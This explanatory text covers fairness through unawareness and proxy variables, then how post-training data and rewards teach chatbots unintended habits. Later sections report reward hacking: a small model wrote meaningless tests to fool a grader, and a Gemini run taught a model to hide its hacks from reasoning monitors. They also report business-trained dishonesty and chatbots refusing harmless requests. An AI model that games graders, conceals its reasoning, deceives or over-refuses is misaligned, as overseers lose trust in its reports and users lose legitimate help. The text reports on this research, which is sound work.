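$$w'_Z = w_Z + w_G\,\delta, \qquad \delta = P(G=1\mid Z=1)-P(G=1\mid Z=0)$$

where $w_Z$ and $w_G$ are the weights in the full model and $w'_Z$ is the flag's weight after the deletion. Here $\delta$ is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the flag inherits 8 of the 10 points.

The average prediction is now $0.9\times 9+0.1\times 1=8.2$ points above $a$ for group A and $0.1\times 9+0.9\times 1=1.8$ points above $a$ for group B, so a gap of 6.4 points remains. The model still sorts people by group, and the other 3.6 points disappeared only because the flag misclassifies a tenth of each group. Someone from group A who lives outside the flagged districts gets a prediction 9 points too low, and someone from group B who lives inside them gets one 9 points too high.

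### Why weak proxies add up

A flag that matches group membership for only 60% of people looks harmless, since the same calculation leaves a gap of just 0.4 points. But a dataset may hold many such flags. Suppose there are $k$ of them, each matching the group for a share $p$ of people, and that within each group the flags are independent of one another. A model that adds up weighted flags then leaves a gap of

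$$10\times\frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\,r^2}, \qquad r = 2p-1$$

| Number of flags | Gap if each matches 60% | Gap if each matches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| 500 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

Each flag is often wrong, but the flags are wrong about different people, so their errors tend to cancel. Real proxies overlap more than these do. People in one district may share shops and schools for reasons unrelated to their group. If so, the gap grows more slowly and may level off below 10. But real datasets can have thousands of inputs.

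Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Classification* chapter of their fairness textbook, give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many similar clues. They call this a redundant encoding. The other inputs already contain information about the trait, so a model retrained without the trait as an explicit input computes essentially the same thing. They also imagine a company that predicts income from DNA. DNA reflects ancestry, which correlates with income in the United States, and removing a few genetic markers would not remove the information about ancestry.

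Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured this accumulation in CVs without names. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to infer each applicant's gender. When the CV listed only the languages the applicant spoke, the model's F1 score was 0.474, about what random guessing would achieve. The score rose to 0.774 when they added school and college activities, to 0.861 when they added volunteering, and to 0.980 when they added hobbies.

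### Race in medical images

Removing proxies by hand is possible only if someone can find them. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays using proxies that nobody could find. Radiologists have widely assumed that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The networks were trained on three large collections of images, and they identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other collections. Networks also recognised race in neck X-rays (0.92) and mammograms (0.81).

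The team then tested possible explanations one at a time. Where two collections gave different results, the table shows both.

| What the model had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index, without the image | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age, without the image | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses, without the image | 0.61, 0.57 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build, without the image | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays that showed no disease | 0.94 |
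| Chest X-rays without the brightest areas, mainly bone | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Chest X-rays, after training on data with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that disease contributes more than the rows above it indicate, although balancing a dataset usually also makes it smaller. No other explanation came close to accounting for the result. Scanner differences, which had let pneumonia networks identify hospitals, did not explain it, because the networks still recognised race in images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Some still recognised race in images that the researchers had filtered until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues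 concluded that it may be impossible to make such models "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race.

However, these networks were trained to find race. A network trained to find pneumonia would use race only if doing so lowered its loss, and the study did not test whether any diagnostic model uses race. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which X-ray models performed worse for some racial groups, and infer that the models may be using race. That is plausible, but the differences in performance could have other causes.

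Some kinds of medical data reveal race less easily. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly to other institutions. These predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. But *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which are simpler data than ultrasound videos.

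### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

Amazon made the best-known attempt to delete proxies one by one. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on anonymous interviews with five people who knew it. In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build programs that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team, which grew to about a dozen people in Edinburgh, made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

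By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating applicants for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. But the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". A reviewer who thought to search for "women's" would have little reason to suspect "captured". Dastin's sources said that, even after the edits, the models could still find other ways of sorting applicants.

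Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations, so it is hard to estimate from this episode how many women lost a job because of the tool. The episode is still good evidence that editing a list of terms is an unreliable way to remove a trait.

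### What language models infer from a CV

Amazon trained its models on its own applicants. A language model that an employer uses to screen CVs has instead learned associations from text its developer chose, before the employer supplied any data. Bias among human recruiters is an older reason to hide names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2004 experiment in which CVs with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks from recruiters than identical CVs with Black-sounding names.

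Language models can infer a person's ethnicity or gender from text that doesn't include a name, using clues such as dialect or the ordinary contents of a CV. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions had the same qualifications and no names, but their languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies suggested different ethnicities and genders. The 18 models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980.

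The models also favoured some versions over others. When they chose between each version and a plain CV with the same qualifications, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by about 7 percentage points on average. Versions suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men did well, and those suggesting Malay and Indian applicants did worst. The researchers chose stereotyped details that people would recognise, and human readers identified the groups as easily as the models did. The differences may be smaller on real CVs, where the clues are usually fainter.

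Other experiments found bias in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line to anonymous CVs saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mainly White (Georgetown and Emory), and the researchers matched them roughly for region and academic standing. Several models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, even when instructed not to discriminate. Models also favoured Black and female applicants in tests that signalled race and gender more directly, when the request included realistic details about the company.

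Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so each decision would have looked like an ordinary judgement about qualifications to anyone who hadn't compared the matched CVs.

Keita and colleagues asked five language models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. The researchers varied these separately on 300 of the CVs, using four of the models in two recruiter roles. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight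 combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Hiding the name would therefore have left much of the difference in place. The remaining difference may not all be bias, because a technical lead and a people manager may do different work.

The group that a model favours varies with the model, the task and the wording of the request. An employer therefore cannot reliably predict it from these results and has to test the particular system it plans to use.

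Language models can also create proxies that were not in the data. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave several models 30 anonymous job-matching profiles and asked them to write German CVs, pairing each profile with the same 40 names. The researchers then removed the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A simple classifier using only the words could still predict whether a CV had been written for a man or a woman, with an AUC of 0.900 for GPT-4o-mini's CVs and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's.

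The most useful clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist that a careful writer might choose to avoid revealing gender. The models used it more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini preferred *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into one form, and Gemini preferred *Profi*. The classifier could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with AUCs of 0.499 and 0.540, so removing the name seems to have worked for ethnicity, at least against a classifier that uses only single words. Leininger and colleagues also caution that recoverable information is only a precondition for discrimination, so a screening system might contain the clue and never use it.

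### Predicting cost in place of illness

In the hiring examples, the unwanted information came in through the inputs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a case in which the fault was in the label. US health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs scored about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

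The program used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its developers deliberately excluded race. Cost seemed a sensible thing to predict because sicker patients generally cost more, insurers already record costs, and an industry comparison of the ten most widely used programs judged them by how well they predicted cost.

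Obermeyer and colleagues could check the scores against patients' health because the hospital had recorded race, diagnoses and test results. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

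When the researchers compared the scores with costs, they found almost no bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The program was predicting cost, as its developers had trained it to do. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost gave them a lower score than equally ill White patients. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes reduced the care that Black patients received.

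An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed this, because its labels would also have been costs. Adding race to the inputs would not have fixed it, because the scores already predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what the models predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

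| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but it also captured less of the spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the scheme to save money. Any of the three labels would have been defensible, and comparing the models only on accuracy would have given little warning of how differently they treated Black patients.

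Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test and had not yet changed patients' care, although the team hoped to include the improvements in a future version. The model did not receive race before or after the change, and the researchers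 needed race only to find the problem and check the solution.

### Leaving the trait out or measuring it

Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for leaving the trait out. This is simple, does not require anyone to give the model sensitive information, and sometimes works. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that a small, carefully chosen set of inputs may contain no good substitute for a trait, and Leininger and colleagues found little trace of ethnicity in the CVs they studied. But a developer can confirm that the information is gone only by trying to predict the trait from the remaining inputs, which requires knowing the trait for at least some people.

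*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) sets out two standard criticisms of leaving out the trait. Other variables can encode it, as the postcode did, and predictions may get worse for everyone. Sometimes they get worse mainly for one group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, ages and drug use. Suppose that, among equal numbers of men and women with identical records, 40% of the men and 20% of the women would reoffend. A score that ignores sex gives everyone 30%, which overstates the women's risk by half. Removing proxies for sex as well would take away any remaining information that could reduce this error.

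Some critics of unawareness, the practice of withholding a trait from a model, want developers to remove the trait's proxies too. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, says this is usually unworkable, partly because developers cannot always anticipate how a model will reconstruct the trait. Amazon's experimental hiring model, for example, reportedly favored verbs that were more common on men's résumés.

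The alternative is to record the trait and use it to find and correct the error. In the postcode example, a developer can train the model on both group and postcode, so that it attributes the full 10 points to group and none to postcode. The developer then sets the group variable to the same value for everyone when making predictions. This removes the gap, and the finished model can make predictions without data on anyone's group. Deleting the variable before training left 6.4 points of the gap, because the model attributed the effect to postcode instead.

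Karvonen and Marks did something similar inside a language model. As it processes text, a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for examples that signalled Black people and for examples that signalled White people, and took the direction from one average to the other, $u$. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

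$$v' = v - \big(\langle v,u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along $u$. The researchers made the same adjustment for gender. Differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The adjustment also worked when a college was the only clue, which suggests that the models had been responding to race and not just to the college's reputation. The models' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This method deletes information, but it works only because the researchers already had examples labelled with the trait.

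The main difficulty in measuring a gap between groups is that many organisations never recorded the trait. They can guess it from proxies, but the guesses distort the measurement. In the postcode example, someone who used the flag to guess group membership would measure an 8-point gap instead of 10. If the flag matched only 60% of people, the measured gap would be 2 points. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) gives an example where the measured disparity was 0.02 but the true one was above 0.10. The paper offers a way to correct the estimate for errors in the guesses, which is more trustworthy than using the guesses uncorrected.

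Recording or guessing people's race also creates data that someone could misuse. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), which develops methods for correcting models using guessed traits, acknowledges that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and recommends using them only to assess and promote fairness. An organisation can reduce the risk by keeping the trait in a separate file for audits. It could still find a fault like the one in the health program, which it could not do without collecting the trait.

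### When a proxy carries legitimate information

The main objection to removing or neutralising proxies is that many of them are useful in their own right. A postcode may indicate flood risk as well as the residents' race, and a robotics club on a CV may indicate skill as well as gender. In a medical example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the right medication sometimes differs between racial groups because race correlates with an underlying cause, so forcing prescriptions to be unrelated to race could harm patients.

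The objection is a good argument against deleting every variable that correlates with a trait, but a weaker one against measuring the trait. Suppose that living in a flagged district itself adds 3 points to the outcome, on top of the 10-point difference between the groups. If the developer deletes the group variable, the flag gets a weight of $3+10\times0.8=11$, which combines the district's own effect with part of the difference between the groups. If the developer trains with both variables, the flag gets a weight of 3. Setting the group variable to the same value for everyone then leaves a gap of $3\times0.8=2.4$ points between the groups, all of it due to the district. Recording the trait therefore lets the developer keep the legitimate part of a proxy's effect and discard the rest, provided that the model includes the other causes that matter.

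People may still disagree about which part is legitimate. Tan and colleagues considered whether their models had simply preferred useful activities. They argued against this because the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In another test, the CVs differed only in the languages listed. None of the advertisements required a particular language, yet all four models tested chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often. Job skills are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and an employer could reasonably value Mandarin without mentioning it in an advertisement.

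A common way to test for discrimination is to compare people who are equal in some relevant respect, for example by checking whether applicants with the same education have the same chance of an interview. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that this can hide discrimination as well as reveal it. An employer could demand more education than a job needs because fewer members of one group have it, and comparing equally educated applicants would not reveal this. Detecting it would require evidence of whether people without the qualification can do the job, and an employer that has never hired any has no such evidence in its records.

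## Incidental patterns in the data and rewards that shape chatbots

The health program's developers used records that insurers kept for other purposes. Chatbot developers have more control, because they write, commission or select much of the data that turns a language model into an assistant, but they still teach the model things they did not intend.

This last stage of development, called post-training, relies on fine-tuning and reward signals. In fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer, and the model learns to predict that answer piece by piece, including its length, layout and phrasing. With a reward signal, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. As with the cow photographs, nothing marks which features made an answer good or which part of the request called for them.

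### Accidental regularities in a dataset

Developers usually assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each with its own purpose, such as teaching the model to write code, refuse dangerous requests or correct a user's mistake. The model also has to learn when to do each one. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that the data demonstrate a behaviour but rarely show when the model shouldn't use it. A model may therefore pick up on anything that sets one dataset apart, including its vocabulary or layout.

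Murray and colleagues traced several such errors in Tülu 3, a chatbot whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has published all of its training data. The model sometimes answered a question about language with computer code if the question used formal words. To find the cause, the researchers looked up the 1,000 closest matches to the unwanted code in the training data and checked what the corresponding requests had in common. Formal, elaborate vocabulary turned up 831 times. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

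Other habits had equally simple origins.

| Regularity in the training data | What Tülu 3 learned to do |
|---|---|
| 220 examples taught the model that Ai2 had made it | It sometimes said that Ai2 had made other organisations' models |
| Several examples refused to give technical details of the iPhone 13 | It refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13 |
| 93% of answers to maths problems with parts marked "1." and "2." included "I hope it is correct" | It often ended answers to two-part maths problems with that phrase |

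Some of the data were bad. In one example, a parent asked how to encourage a child to read and the response was a short story, and Tülu 3 learned to answer some simple questions with fiction. A reviewer could catch that by reading the example. But a coding request that contains "elucidate" looks fine on its own. The problem appears only when someone compares thousands of examples across datasets, and Murray and colleagues note that developers may never audit the combined collection.

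These regularities can also distort test scores. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the problems used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other maths data. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers used sympy, an algebra program. Tülu 3 cannot run sympy, so it sometimes made up the program's output. When researchers added LaTeX to problems from a different collection without changing their meaning, the model used sympy about 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

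They also put 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for answers such as "YES" or "No". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, barely changed, so the new layout had not made the questions harder in general.

### Learning to reject true statements

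Murray and colleagues tested cause and effect most directly, using a dataset of about 11,000 requests that taught Tülu 3 to disagree with users when appropriate. About 250 of the requests asked about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correctly denied them. After training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

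On those 250 examples, the rule "reject the claim if it is false" gives the same answers as "reject the claim if the question has this form". The researchers retrained the model with different numbers of false and true claims. Using fewer false claims or adding more true ones reduced the mistaken rejections, and every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

Removing the larger dataset also made the model less likely to reject true claims. The 250 invention questions were therefore only part of the cause, and anyone who examined only those would have underestimated the problem.

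Murray and colleagues followed three other habits like these through two further stages of Tülu 3's training, which used reward signals. The habits grew stronger or weaker with no clear pattern, but generally did not disappear. Larger versions of the model had them too, although the smallest version showed them most consistently. The retraining experiments covered only fine-tuning, so their results can't be used to predict how strong a habit will be after full training.

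### Similar errors in commercial chatbots

Leading chatbots of late 2025 made mistakes that look similar. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku always said no to "Does 2+5=7?" and never said no to "Can 2+5=7?", and the researchers found no clear rule for which wordings led it to say no. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

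A program found such cases by generating requests, using another model to score the replies for a particular fault, and building new requests from the features of those whose replies scored worst. The table gives the share of the program's 75 final results that actually had the fault.

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
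|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

These figures come from a search for failures, so they are far higher than the rates in ordinary use. But the failures recurred when the researchers reworded the requests. Over 100 runs of each new version, the models usually failed in tens of per cent of attempts. Adding Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

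The companies do not publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues could not trace these errors as they had in Tülu 3. Accidental patterns probably explain many of them, but this has not been proven for any particular error.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

Reward signals can teach accidental habits too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one from the first complaints to its cause. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

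The habit had not lowered any test score enough to prompt a search. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, and only someone who read many conversations with the word already in mind would have noticed the pattern.

A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That setting added a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request, with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

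The instructions explained some of this, but mentions of goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

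The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and creature metaphors happened to score well. Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.5. After ten rounds, the odds are about 58 times what they were, and goblins appear in roughly 1 answer in 18.

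### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. Training changes the weights that the model uses for every conversation, so the habit could spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

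OpenAI also identified a feedback loop, which arises because developers often reuse a model's own answers as fine-tuning data. If some of those answers mention goblins, fine-tuning teaches the model to mention them more often, and the next batch of answers may contain even more. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

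In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and covered all animals and creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

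The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins, and GPT-5.5 shows that removing the personality was not enough to end the habit. OpenAI did not report training a comparable model without the reward or without the reused answers, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### When a habit stays in its context

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask why some habits spread beyond the instructions under which a model learned them. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing too readily with users, or reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score instead of doing the task properly. They trained each model on each behaviour with 15 different system prompts, one per training run, which gave 120 fine-tuned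 models.

They then tested each model under its own training prompt and under the others, and calculated how narrowly the behaviour had stayed in place:

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}B_i$$

Here $B_{\text{train}}$ is how often the behaviour appears under the training prompt, and $B_i$ is how often it appears under each of the $n$ other prompts. After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so $\Delta$ was 16.6 percentage points. A large $\Delta$ would mean the habit had mostly stayed in its original context.

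The researchers propose that a model's default persona, the way it responds without special instructions, also influences its responses under other instructions. Training that alters the default should therefore affect the model's behavior under all instructions, while training under very different instructions should have a more local effect. In one test, they trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. Telling it to refuse them then lowered its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, but the original model had accepted none.

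Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt was from the default by averaging the model's activations over 10,000 web texts, with and without the prompt, and comparing the two averages. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to it. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The researchers recommend using the distance only to rank prompts, since it cannot predict exactly how far a behaviour will spread.

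A correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the distance deliberately. They first trained Qwen3-4B to respond to ordinary web text under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, which reduced the distance between the two conditions. They then taught it each behaviour under the playful prompt. The gap $\Delta$ fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for agreeing too readily and from 18.5 to −0.1 for reward hacking, so reward hacking became about as common elsewhere as under the training prompt. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

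Earlier training had a similar effect. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and later taught it to agree too readily under other prompts, the gap for the second behaviour fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The unrelated goblin training had made the excessive agreement spread further.

This may help explain ChatGPT's goblins. The small models that learned to mention goblins under the playful prompt mostly did so only under that prompt, whereas ChatGPT began mentioning them outside its Nerdy responses while the Nerdy training was still under way. ChatGPT had already been through much more training, which could have made its Nerdy responses more like its default ones. Nobody has tested this on ChatGPT, which is much larger than the models in the experiments.

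The theory also suggests a way to contain a habit. During fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the model responds by default:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $f_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $f_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning, $s_0$ is the default context and $x$ is a request. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities for possible answers differ. With this penalty, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 4.5% of answers under other prompts, down from 39.4%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%.

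Developers could use this method without knowing which habit to look for, so it could help with unexpected ones, such as mentioning goblins. The chatbot would still mention goblins to anyone who chose the Nerdy personality.

In a separate experiment with reward signals, a similar penalty nearly eliminated reward hacking, even under the training prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could exploit by writing its own meaningless test. After ordinary training, the model did this in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt, and the model kept most of its improvement at programming. A standard penalty on changes to the model's responses during training also stopped the hacking, but it prevented most of that improvement.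 The experiment covered one small model and one known flaw in a grader, so other kinds of reward hacking may be harder to suppress.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any model Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

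During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks in its reasoning at the start and 36.4% by the end. The penalty discouraged the model from writing about hacking but did not stop it from hacking, so anyone who judged progress by reading the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

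In a comparable run without access to the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause, although this compares only two runs. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Business skills and dishonesty

Removing the training that causes a problem can also remove something useful. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with other AI agents that might try to exploit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so the company left it out of Opus 4.8.

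Anthropic does not explain how its researchers traced the dishonesty to this training or why the two were connected. One possible reason is that bluffing often leads to better deals, so rewarding good deals also rewards some deception. The dishonesty would then have arisen much as the goblins did, because it happened to accompany high scores.

The drawback was weaker performance in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Models can run at different effort settings, which affect how much work they put into a task. At the highest setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the next-highest setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787, respectively. Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals, but Andon Labs found no clear cases of the troubling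 conduct seen in other recent models.

Opus 4.8 was also more honest than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's other measures. But the two models differed in more than the business training, so neither the gain in honesty nor the loss of income shows exactly how much effect that training had.

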